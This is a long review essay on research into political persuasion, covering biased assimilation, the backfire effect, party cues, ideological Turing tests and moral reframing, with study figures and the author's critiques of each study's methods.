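Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, picked Stanford undergraduates with firm views, half of them for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty prevents murders and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers had made both up, and they varied which research method went with which finding, so neither side had the better study overall. The students rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty found the study that favoured it 3.2 points more convincing than the other one, and opponents found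 the same study 2.2 points less convincing. Supporters also reported that their own opinions had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

Lord and colleagues relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. A supporter who says he has moved further in favour may only mean that he is in favour, as with the Alabama voters asked about Roy Moore. Velez and Liu (2024) recount in *Confronting Core Issues* that researchers who measured attitudes directly failed to reproduce the result. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Some shifts that look like polarisation come from people who had no view and adopted a moderate one.

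Worse, the experiment had no control group. Every student read both studies, so nobody could tell what effect either one had. Coppock and the political scientist Andrew Guess reran the experiment online with 682 people, of whom 118 got the original mixture of evidence. Like the Stanford students, those 118 rated the unwelcome study as worse, and supporters and opponents reported moving in opposite directions. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly given other participants different amounts of evidence for and against. Comparing these groups showed that supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they were given, even though they rated unwelcome evidence as worse. This held whether the researchers asked people about their opinions or about how much they had changed.

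There is a hint of this in the 1979 figures. When the students had seen only a study's results, and not yet the details and criticisms of it, both sides reported shifting their views in the direction of those results. The evidence of deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty, and the contrary evidence moved supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points against it.

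### The backfire dispute

The idea that facts backfire comes mostly from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Mother Jones' *The Backfire Effect* (2008) described one of their experiments before they published it in 2010. Volunteers read the Bush administration's claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and some also read that an official report in 2004 had concluded Iraq had none. Among conservatives, 34% of those who read only the claims thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. In a second study, according to Velez and Liu, the effect appeared only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler suspected that people who argue hard against a correction remind themselves of so many reasons for their belief that they end up surer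 of it.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported their early results. They had shown 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and found a backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons, which disappeared when they worded the correction more simply. The finished study covered 52 topics in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, using misleading statements by politicians from both main American parties. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections produced a statistically significant move towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, Wood and Porter found neither a clear improvement nor a backfire. People were slightly less responsive to corrections when the politician shared their ideology.

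Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to test journalists' fact-checks, and Velez and Liu list that study among the failures to reproduce the effect. The original result may have been a fluke, or it may depend on the subject and wording used.

These experiments are about factual beliefs, and a conservative who accepts that Iraq had no such weapons can still think the invasion was right.

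### Moving in parallel

Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book on policy opinions, contains the best evidence on the strong form of the claim. Across 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage, immigration and free trade, he found that after reading an argument, opposing groups moved in the same direction and by similar small amounts. He calls this persuasion in parallel because a graph of the two groups' average opinions, with and without the argument, looks like two parallel lines that start far apart.

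In one experiment, the treatment group read a *Wall Street Journal* article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator who was running for president. Paul called for a flat tax of 14.5%, mostly on grounds of fairness, and blamed corruption in Washington for the complicated tax code. Coppock describes the article as insidery, a little punchy and short of strong evidence. Paul was competing against other Republicans, so Democrats were not the article's obvious audience. Coppock and his co-authors gave it to 860 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and to 518 policy professionals such as congressional staff and journalists. These readers and a control group that read nothing then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7.

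| | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | +1.13 (± 0.4) | +0.54 (± 0.3) |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 (± 0.5) | +0.29 (± 0.4) |

The figures in brackets are approximate margins of error. Among the online workers, the effect on Democrats is about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a lot for a single article. The estimated effect on Democratic professionals is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

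Calling these effects "parallel" is generous. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, so among the online workers the article moved both parties towards a flat tax but widened the gap between them by about 0.6 points. Coppock grants that groups don't respond by exactly the same amount, but maintains that the differences are rarely big enough to matter politically and that none of his experiments moved any group backwards. The second point matters more to someone addressing opponents, because half the usual effect is still worth having.

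Ten days later, the effect on the professionals had shrunk by more than half. Among the online workers, 80% of the effect remained for Republicans and 58% for Democrats. The flat-tax article was one of five opinion pieces that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. On average, the five pieces moved readers by about half a point on the same scale. The effects faded little after the tenth day and lasted at least a month. The articles barely changed readers' opinions on other subjects.

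The two parties can disagree a great deal even if they respond to arguments in much the same way. Coppock thinks they disagree mainly because they hear different arguments and follow different leaders. Suppose two people start at 50 on a scale of support for some policy, and each argument they hear moves them two points in its direction. If one hears ten arguments for the policy and the other hears ten against, they end up at 70 and 30, although neither has resisted any argument.

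### The issues people care about most

Proponents of motivated reasoning reasonably objected that people defend the opinions that matter to them, and that most of the participants probably had no strong feelings about a flat tax. Guess and Coppock had tried to meet this objection by testing messages about guns days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and still found little sign of polarisation. But some of their participants may not have cared much about guns, even while the subject dominated the news.

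Yamil Velez trained at Stony Brook University, where Milton Lodge and Charles Taber had built the leading political theory of motivated reasoning. In New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, Velez describes wanting to give that theory the most generous test possible, which meant asking each person what they cared about. In five experiments, Velez and Liu asked participants to name a political issue that mattered deeply to them and state their position. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments tailored to their answers, which covered 66 topics.

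In the first two experiments, people read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. In the first experiment, 25% of the replies to opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with about 9% of the replies to supporting ones. But no group's position hardened on average, even when the researchers had told people to judge the arguments by their existing beliefs. The few clear changes were towards less certainty. In the third experiment, people who read a passionate paragraph by GPT-3 against their view rated their agreement with their own stated position about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people who read an unrelated text. The effect was larger among those who knew more about politics.

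People had started close to the top of the scale, at 97% certain on average in the first experiment, so they had almost no room to become surer. For the last two experiments, Velez and Liu therefore measured how willing people were to defend their view in public and how much they would give up for it. They also made the arguments nastier. Someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

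This time, some people did become more committed to their position. In the fourth experiment, the attack raised both their readiness to make sacrifices for their position and their willingness to defend it in public by about 0.2 points. The fifth experiment compared a nasty argument with a civil one. The nasty argument again made people readier to make sacrifices, by 0.2 points, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to defend their position in public. The civil argument lowered that willingness by 0.22 points and had no clear effect on their readiness to make sacrifices.

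Velez and Liu conclude that backfire happens, but only when a vicious attack targets a deeply held view. Even that may be a little strong, because only one of the two measures gave the same result twice, and someone who has been insulted may be more eager to defend free universities without becoming more certain that they are a good idea. On this evidence, a critic risks more by calling a free-market believer a dupe than by telling him that private power is wrong.

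Two later experiments fit the same pattern. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans, on immigration in one study and on teachers' politics in the classroom in the other. The messages moved people's views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. They did much less to make people see their opponents' views as reasonable and worthy of respect.

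### When the listener's own side disagrees

Coppock excludes group cues, which are information about which groups support a position, from his claim. For example, the news that Republicans in Congress are backing a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, so this kind of message can push opposing audiences apart.

Advocates often give reasons and a group cue together. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner demanding a wall on the Mexican border. Her support for the wall would have been 2 out of 100 without the uncle, and after dinner it is 1 because she now associates the wall with bigotry. But her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25 because some of what he said about it made sense, and her liking for him falls from 90 to 8.

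Studies have long found that party cues change people's opinions. Cohen (2003), in *Party over policy*, showed that group identity strongly shapes people's views and that they notice little of its influence. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* describes an experiment in which people who learned how each party had voted on a bill moved towards the position of their own party's politicians. One theory is that the cue triggers party loyalty, which then stops people from taking in opposing arguments.

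Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Each gave an opinion on five of 24 issues. Beforehand, they saw either their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither. With invented numbers, for a policy that the message supports and the leader opposes, the rival predictions look like this:

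| What people see | Support if loyalty shuts out the message | Support if people weigh both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| The message | 55 | 55 |
| Their leader's position | 42 | 42 |
| Both | 42 | 47 |

The results matched the last column. The message moved people about as much whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed, across issues and demographic groups. For example, Trump voters read a paragraph arguing that waterboarding terrorist suspects rarely produces reliable intelligence. It made them less supportive of waterboarding, even when they were told that Trump supported it. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and found that the results held up, but they did not repeat the experiment with new people.

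This is only partly good news for an advocate, because the leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did. Someone who hears both can still end up further from the advocate's view than she started, like the people at 47 in the table. Participants also saw the leader's position without any reasons for it. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that partisan media usually supply such reasons.

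Party cues may be weaker outside surveys, however. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Rasmus Skytte, reports that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* also found in three survey experiments that a party's endorsement counted for less when people read that lobbyists and donors had influenced it.

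Reminding people that they belong to opposing camps can make them disagree more, even without an argument or an endorsement. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of some of their 12,960 American participants to an economic or cultural conflict, without giving them any news. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8% to 35%. An advocate who presents a proposal as one camp's fight against another may therefore lose some of the support her reasons would have won from opponents.

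### Outside the survey

Nearly all of these participants were taking a survey and read what the researchers gave them. Outside a study, few Democrats would finish a thousand words by Rand Paul on the tax code. If an article moves the opponents who read it by five points, but only one in fifty reads it, the average shift among all opponents is a tenth of a point. Most participants also saw one message once, with no rebuttal. In a real campaign the other side replies, often through a channel the audience prefers, and the effect starts to fade within days.

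A few people can also move away from a position even when the average opinion moves towards it. If six readers in ten move ten points towards it, one in ten moves ten points away and the rest stay put, the average gain is five points. These researchers divided people by party or by starting opinion, which would reveal a backfire among all opponents but might miss one among a small, angry minority.

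### What remains of the strong form

Ordinary arguments that weren't tailored to their readers moved people who disagreed, usually by a few points. The strong claim that arguments fail or backfire with opposing audiences if they ignore the audience's premises is therefore wrong as a general rule.

These experiments were not designed to test what happens when an audience rejects a premise, though. The researchers sorted people by party or by their opinion of the conclusion, and people can oppose a conclusion while accepting most of the reasons for it. For example, the paragraph on waterboarding cited the CIA's own conclusion that such techniques seldom work and ended with "America is better than that", and a Trump voter can agree with both. Tappin and colleagues suspect that their messages worked by appealing to values and identities other than party. If so, the messages did start from premises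 that their readers held, though nobody had chosen them for that reason.

The free-market believer who denies that private power is wrong in itself is a harder case. To study people like him, researchers would have to ask participants whether they accept that premise before showing them an argument that depends on it. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the strong form is true of arguments whose main premise the listener rejects outright. But his refusal is a poor guide to how other free-market believers would respond, because many may never have considered the premise, or may half accept it.

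## Do advocates notice that they are arguing from their own premises?

The critic knew she was talking to a man who believed in free markets, but she still opened with her own premise about private power. In 2015 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two studies of how often people do this when trying to persuade an opponent.

They sorted arguments using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On average, American liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity.

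For the first study, Feinberg and Willer recruited 93 liberals on Mechanical Turk who supported same-sex marriage and asked each to write four or five sentences that would convince conservatives who opposed it. They told the writers that real conservatives would read the arguments, and that anyone who persuaded them would enter a draw for $50. In the second study, 84 conservatives who wanted English to be the official language of the United States wrote to liberals who didn't, with the same prize offered.

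Research assistants who did not know what the researchers expected then read each argument and marked whether it appealed to conservative values, appealed to liberal values, or contradicted the audience's values. An argument could receive more than one label. The first study used four assistants and counted a label if at least three agreed, with a fifth assistant settling ties. The second study used five and required four to agree, with a sixth brought in when only three did. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the assistants' agreement averaged 0.70 in the first study and 0.76 in the second. Feinberg and Willer call this moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

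| Share of arguments that… | Liberals writing to conservatives | Conservatives writing to liberals |
|---|---|---|
| used any moral argument | 86% | 79% |
| appealed to the writer's own side's values | 74% | 70% |
| appealed to the audience's values | 9% | 8% |
| contradicted the audience's values | 34% | 14% |

A typical liberal wrote that gay people deserve the same rights as everyone else. Four times as many liberals contradicted conservative values as appealed to them, and one told readers that their religion "should play no part in the laws of the United States". Among conservatives, 14% contradicted liberal values and 8% appealed to them, a difference small enough to be chance. The few who appealed to liberal values argued, for example, that a common language would reduce discrimination against immigrants.

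These figures don't show whether the writers adjusted their arguments a little for opponents or not at all, because Feinberg and Willer didn't ask anyone to write for their own side. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) also note in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* that, according to the theory, everyone cares about all five foundations to some degree. So an argument from fairness appeals to something a conservative gives less weight, which is a milder problem than the critic's, whose listener gave her premise no weight.

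Still, very few of these people argued from the other side's values, even with a prize for doing it well. They may not have noticed that their audience cared about different things, may not have known how to build a case from those things, or may not have wanted to.

### Would they use the other argument if they had it?

In a first attempt to test this, Feinberg and Willer gave 171 liberals two articles for same-sex marriage, one based on fairness and one on loyalty, and gave 105 conservatives two articles for military spending. When asked which article would persuade opponents better, 64% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives picked the one reframed around the opponents' values. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the liberals did only somewhat better than chance. Of the people who picked the reframed article, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives said they would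 not present it. So about half of all the liberals and 80% of the conservatives both recognised the reframed article as more persuasive and were willing to use it.

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied this unwillingness more closely. They asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for conservative neighbours and to choose between two opening messages. The messages had nearly the same content, but one used liberal language and the other used conservative language about country and duty. Unlike Feinberg and Willer, they did not first ask participants which message would work better, but 73% still chose the conservative one.

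Participants who rejected the liberal message mostly said the other one was more likely to work. Those who chose the liberal message mostly said they wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. The odds of choosing it were about 50% higher for each extra point, out of seven, that participants gave to staying true to their beliefs, and about 40% lower for each extra point they gave to effectiveness. They answered these questions after choosing, though, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made on instinct.

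The written comments are less clear-cut than the statistics. One participant who refused the conservative message conceded that it might work better in some places but found it "too disingenuous". Others refused it because they thought it sounded pushy and would put conservatives off, which is a judgement about persuasion rather than integrity. Many who chose it did so to avoid the phrase "greedy corporations" in the liberal version. A few chose it out of contempt, on the grounds that conservatives don't care about poor people anyway, which shows that people can pick a message that fits an audience without sympathizing with that audience.

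Using the conservative message made people only slightly uncomfortable. On a five-point scale, those who chose it rated feelings such as dishonesty at 1.28 for their own choice and 1.16 for the message they had turned down, both close to the minimum. Whether such discomfort is a good reason to refuse is a moral question.

If only about a quarter of liberals won't use a reframed message they are given, unwillingness probably isn't the main reason nine in ten didn't write one. The two groups were arguing about different issues, and agreeing to use a message in an imaginary workshop is easier than making a speech, but the gap is large. Most of the writers seem either not to have thought of their audience's values or not to have been able to argue from them.

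### Can people state the other side's case?

Advocates might not think of an audience's values because they don't know them. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check, which he called the ideological Turing test. It adapts the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, by having a person try to pass for a believer in a view they reject. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, a liberal, who had said that liberals can explain the conservative view coherently because they actually listen (quoted in Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test*). According to LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberals with doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

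Nobody seems to have run the test in quite that form, but several researchers have tried simpler versions. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people in Britain on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid vaccines or veganism. Each gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's genuine reasons. About 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism, and neither side of any debate did clearly better than the other.

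The pass mark was sometimes low. Non-vegans gave the genuine arguments against veganism an average rating of only 4.49 out of 7, which the researchers rounded to 4, "neither agree nor disagree". When non-vegans had to agree or strongly agree, only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed. Brand and colleagues had also edited sarcasm out of the arguments. For example, they changed a line calling vaccine refusers idiots who expect to become magnetic to "I think I will become magnetic". Surprisingly, people who spent more time reading about the topic, or discussing it with opponents, did no better.

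Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 study in which researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to one of the parties. Half were randomly assigned to write as members of the other party. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Another 746 people, who earned more for correct guesses, tried to tell the real statements from the fake ones. They did no better than chance, even when judging statements from supposed members of their own party. Strong partisans were just as good at faking as moderates.

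*The straw man effect* (2022), by Mike Yeomans, seems to contradict this. Yeomans paid Americans on both sides of the ObamaCare debate to describe the most common arguments for and against it, and concluded that they had a limited ability to imitate their opponents. But he compared the arguments using software, which is harder to fool than a human reader. His participants couldn't reliably tell genuine arguments from imitations either, and in the American party experiment, a statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for people. So imitations probably differ from genuine arguments in ways that most readers miss. In Yeomans's data, the imitations were less extreme than the genuine arguments, although a straw man usually exaggerates the opposing view. People who knew more about politics described their own side better but not the other.

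Short written statements are also an easy version of the test. Anyone who follows the news can repeat the other party's slogans, and the writers didn't face the hour of questioning that Caplan had wanted. The critic could probably write a hundred decent words on why a firm that grew by pleasing its customers has done nothing wrong, and still open her own argument with private power. None of these experiments tested whether advocates can find a reason for their position among an opponent's beliefs, which is a different skill from knowing why the opponent holds his.

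Imitating the other side may affect the person who does it. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into a game for 203 people. Those who argued for the opposite side felt less hostile towards their opponents on that issue, and their own positions shifted.

### The steps a speaker leaves out

Advocates can also misjudge how much background their listeners share. In a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used the term inferential distance for the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker is claiming. He suggested that people expect this distance to be short because, for most of human history, members of a small band knew nearly all the same things. Someone who had found an oasis didn't need to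 explain what an oasis was. In his experience, when an explanation fails today, the speaker usually goes back one step but needs to go back two or more.

The evolutionary part is a guess, but the problem is familiar. Suppose the critic tells the free-market believer that the company should not be allowed to sell its own goods on its website. He doesn't see why, so she explains that it can push rivals' products down the search results. He still doesn't see why, because shops have always put their own brands at eye level. She hasn't mentioned that small sellers have nowhere else to go, or that the company can see their sales figures and copy whatever sells. These are so obvious to her that she doesn't think of them as premises. Even if he half accepts each one when he hears it, his doubts about them add up, as they do with stated premises.

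Feinberg and Willer's coding would not have detected this kind of gap, because the critic and the listener could have identical values and still be three steps apart in the argument. It is easier to close than a clash of values, since the critic can explain the missing steps once she knows what they are. Asking the listener where he got lost is probably the quickest way to find out.

### Guessing what will work

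An advocate who notices the problem still has to choose a better argument, and people are poor judges of which arguments persuade. In the American party experiment, the writers also predicted what share of readers would believe them. Their average guess was about right, but each writer's guess was almost unrelated to the share who actually believed that writer.

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals, who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One reason may be that competing messages usually have similar effects.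 Even so, a consultant paid to pick a campaign's most persuasive message probably can't do it.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and practitioners of behavioural science were a little more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts had some relation to the results. All the groups overestimated the messages' effects, especially among Democrats, whom the messages hardly influenced. Such overconfidence matters to an advocate deciding whether to write a second version of a speech.

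Many campaigns now test their advertisements instead of relying on judgement. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) collected the tests that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, which covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. A small local group can't run tests like these, but it can at least show a draft leaflet to a few people from its intended audience.

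### Can people learn to do it?

Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, tested Perspectives, an online course of five to eight half-hour lessons on moral foundations, disagreement and related subjects. They randomly assigned university classes to take it immediately or later. After about seven weeks, before the second group had started, all the students took a six-question quiz. Each question described a liberal or a conservative with a particular position and asked which of four arguments would be the most effective moral argument for changing that person's mind. For a conservative who opposes universal healthcare, the right answer was about the nation's standing in the world and patriotic families. The wrong answers were based on compassion, equal access and economic research.

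Students who had taken the course got 61% of the answers right and the others got 49%, a difference of less than one question in six. In a second study, 300 students took the quiz before and after the course, and their average rose from 3.36 to 4.07 out of six. This study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions twice.

I would trust the first result more if the researchers had analysed more than 320 of the 775 students they began with. Many of the others never took the quiz. The researchers also assigned whole classes to the course but compared students as if they had assigned each one separately, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Two of the three researchers work for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, which makes the course.

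A bigger problem is that the researchers took the quiz's right answers from the course's own lesson on moral foundations, so students could score well by applying the theory even if the argument they picked would not have persuaded a real conservative. Selterman and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have been different if students had written an argument instead of picking one, and that people who can spot a reframed message may still not want to use it.

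The quiz also gave a few hints about who finds this easy. People who saw the world in all-or-nothing terms scored lower, and those who scored higher on one of two measures of intellectual humility did slightly better. This fits the finding that *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, although that study relied on readers' ratings, which are a weak guide to how persuasive an argument is.

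Feinberg and Willer's writing task would be a better test of the course. People who had and hadn't taken the course could write four or five sentences to a real opponent, and coders who didn't know who had taken it could count how many in each group appealed to the opponent's values. A third group could skip the course and just write down what their opponent cares about before starting. If that prompt worked as well as the lessons, the writers in the original study probably knew enough already and hadn't stopped to think about it.

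## Does putting the case in the audience's own values work?

Hardly any of Feinberg and Willer's writers had argued in the other side's moral terms, so the two also tested arguments of that kind. In four small experiments, people became more favourable to a position after reading a case for it in their own side's moral terms. Much larger studies have since found smaller gains, and in some of them it made little difference whose values the message used.

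The experiments rest on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists based partly on surveys of thousands of people around the world. In the theory, care means protecting others from harm, and fairness means equal treatment and returning what one receives. Loyalty is to a group such as a nation, and authority covers respect for leaders and traditions. Purity covers disgust at what seems unclean and reverence for what seems sacred. Feinberg and Willer drew on loyalty or purity to reframe a case for conservatives, and on fairness to reframe one for liberals.

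### Four experiments

Participants read an article of 260 to 350 words, written like a newspaper opinion piece, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements about the policy.

| Position (participants) | Reframed argument | Compared with | Gain among the position's usual opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care (258) | Purity: more uninsured people means more unclean, infected Americans | Fairness: health care is a right | Conservatives: +0.38 for ObamaCare, +0.26 for universal health care |
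| High military spending (306) | Fairness: the military helps poor people overcome disadvantage | Loyalty and authority: the military unites a great nation | Liberals: +0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage (261) | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | Conservatives: +0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage (same experiment) | Loyalty, as above | An article on the history of skiing | Conservatives: +0.52 |
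| English as the official language (278) | Fairness: learning English protects immigrants from discrimination | An article on the history of neckties | Liberals: +0.42 |

One point on these scales is a quarter of the range, so the gains are about 7 to 15 points out of 100. Those are large gains, since Coppock considers five points normal when people who read an opinion piece are compared with people who read nothing.

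In the military experiment, liberals who read the fairness article also agreed more strongly, by 0.63 points, that the military reduces inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for their greater support for spending. So the article seems to have raised their support by changing what they thought military spending does about inequality, which they already cared a lot about.

Only the marriage experiment had the three groups needed to test the weak form of the claim. Conservatives who read the fairness article ended up with about the same views as those who read the skiing article, so the loyalty article must have attracted them. In the experiments on health care and military spending, everyone read one of two arguments, so the results don't show whether the reframed article attracted people or the usual one put them off. The language experiment didn't include the usual argument,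 that a shared language unites the country, so it can't show that reframing works better.

The samples were also small. Each experiment divided fewer than 310 people from across the political range between two or three articles. In the health care experiment, a gap had to be at least about nine points out of 100 to be statistically significant, and the gain for universal health care was smaller. In the language experiment, the article moved liberals and not conservatives, as the theory predicts, but the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant either.

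Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects. If a reframed article's true advantage were two points, an experiment of this size would find a significant gain only if chance made the advantage look more than four times as large. Each experiment would then have had only about one chance in 15 of succeeding, yet all four did, so luck alone doesn't explain the results. The true advantage may have been larger on these issues. The researchers may also have had some freedom in choosing their analyses, or other attempts may have failed and gone unpublished.

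The "conservatives" in the table weren't very conservative either. Feinberg and Willer used all their participants' answers to estimate the effect on someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. Their samples leaned liberal, so in the health care experiment this person scored about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The estimates for liberals are for people who really were liberal, scoring around 2. A purity argument for health care might still work on committed conservatives, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

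Attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success. Chen (2026) notes that a 2020 study found moral reframing raised environmental concern and support for climate policies, but that a 2022 replication found no effect on what people intended to do.

### What a match adds on average

Moral reframing is one of many techniques that fit a message to people's goals, needs or values, such as telling ambitious people that volunteering will help their careers. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, pooled 702 experiments on such matching, with 206,482 participants. Matched messages did better than their comparisons, with an average effect of r = 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be 12 points.

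An advocate shouldn't plan on 12 points. Nearly two thirds of the experiments used students, and matching did more to sell products than to change health behaviour. Results also varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimated ranges for the correlation a new experiment would find, and these mostly ran from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50, so a matched message has a real chance of doing worse than the alternative. The average correlation was 0.14 when researchers guessed people's motives from some other characteristic and 0.17 when they measured the motives, though that difference could be chance. In most experiments on moral reframing, researchers guess people's values from their politics.

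*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reanalyzes many meta-analyses, each of which pooled experiments comparing two versions of a message. It reaches the gloomier conclusion that the choice of version makes little difference to persuasiveness and can't be counted on to work, even when researchers specify the conditions in which it should.

The measured benefit of matching also depends on the comparison message. The average correlation was 0.30 when that message conflicted with people's motives, but 0.17 when it was generic. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from mismatched messages being less persuasive than generic ones.

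In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) tested whether matching a message to the audience's values persuades people or only avoids putting them off. They showed 1,101 Americans one of three advertisements for an invented charity that worked on crime and relations with the police. In the liberal version the charity offered services to people with criminal records, in the conservative one it set up neighbourhood watch groups, and in the neutral one it met community leaders. They estimated that a moderate liberal's opinion of the charity was about one standard deviation lower after the conservative advertisement than after the neutral one, but only 0.07 standard deviations higher after the liberal one. For most people the neutral version did at least as well as the matched one. Without the neutral version, the results would have looked like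 strong evidence for matching.

These advertisements differed in both what the charity did and how they described it, and they used openly political labels. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect less of a clash in moral reframing, because conservatives also care about fairness and don't usually feel attacked by an appeal to it. The marriage experiment supports this, since conservatives who read the fairness article ended up with about the same views as those who read the skiing article. A critic of a technology company who can't find an argument that fits her audience's values may still gain a good deal by dropping an argument that insults them.

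Religious messages offer another test of the same idea, because they should move believers, who already accept their premises, more than other people. Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, reanalysed 43 experiments, many of which had reported that pattern. A religious message moved people about one point out of 100 on average, whether compared with no message or with a secular message of similar content, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. People with a religion responded no more than people without one, and devout people responded no more than less devout people. Individual estimates of the effect of a religious message ranged from −14 to +31 points, so a researcher who happened to run one of the successful experiments would have had good reason to believe in the technique.

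### Two large tests on climate change

Climate change is a natural subject for moral reframing in the United States because the parties differ in how concerned they are about it. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, first tried to repeat the results of three much-cited strategies for talking about it. Across five studies with 3,216 people, they found limited evidence that these strategies persuaded people.

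Voelkel and colleagues then ran a megastudy, an experiment that tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. The journal had accepted their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose their analyses after seeing the results. They tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten shifted several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. Republicans and Democrats responded in much the same way, which the researchers regard as evidence against theories that messages work better on the group they are aimed at. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

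Willer was one of the researchers. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that messages about the scientific consensus did most to convince people that the world has warmed. Those messages make a factual argument and don't appeal to either side's values, although they depend on people trusting scientists. Voelkel compared the messages to a physical therapy session, which shows what would have to change but doesn't cure anybody.

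Reframing did better in a second megastudy. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, invited other researchers to submit ways of getting people to act on climate change, and tested 17 of them on 31,324 Americans. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague submitted a purity message, which told people that pollution was tainting America's sacred natural monuments and asked them to write about whether the country's nature should stay pure. It produced a 6-point gain on a combined measure of financial action, which covered real donations and promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. Among Republicans the gain was 7 points, the largest for any of the 17.

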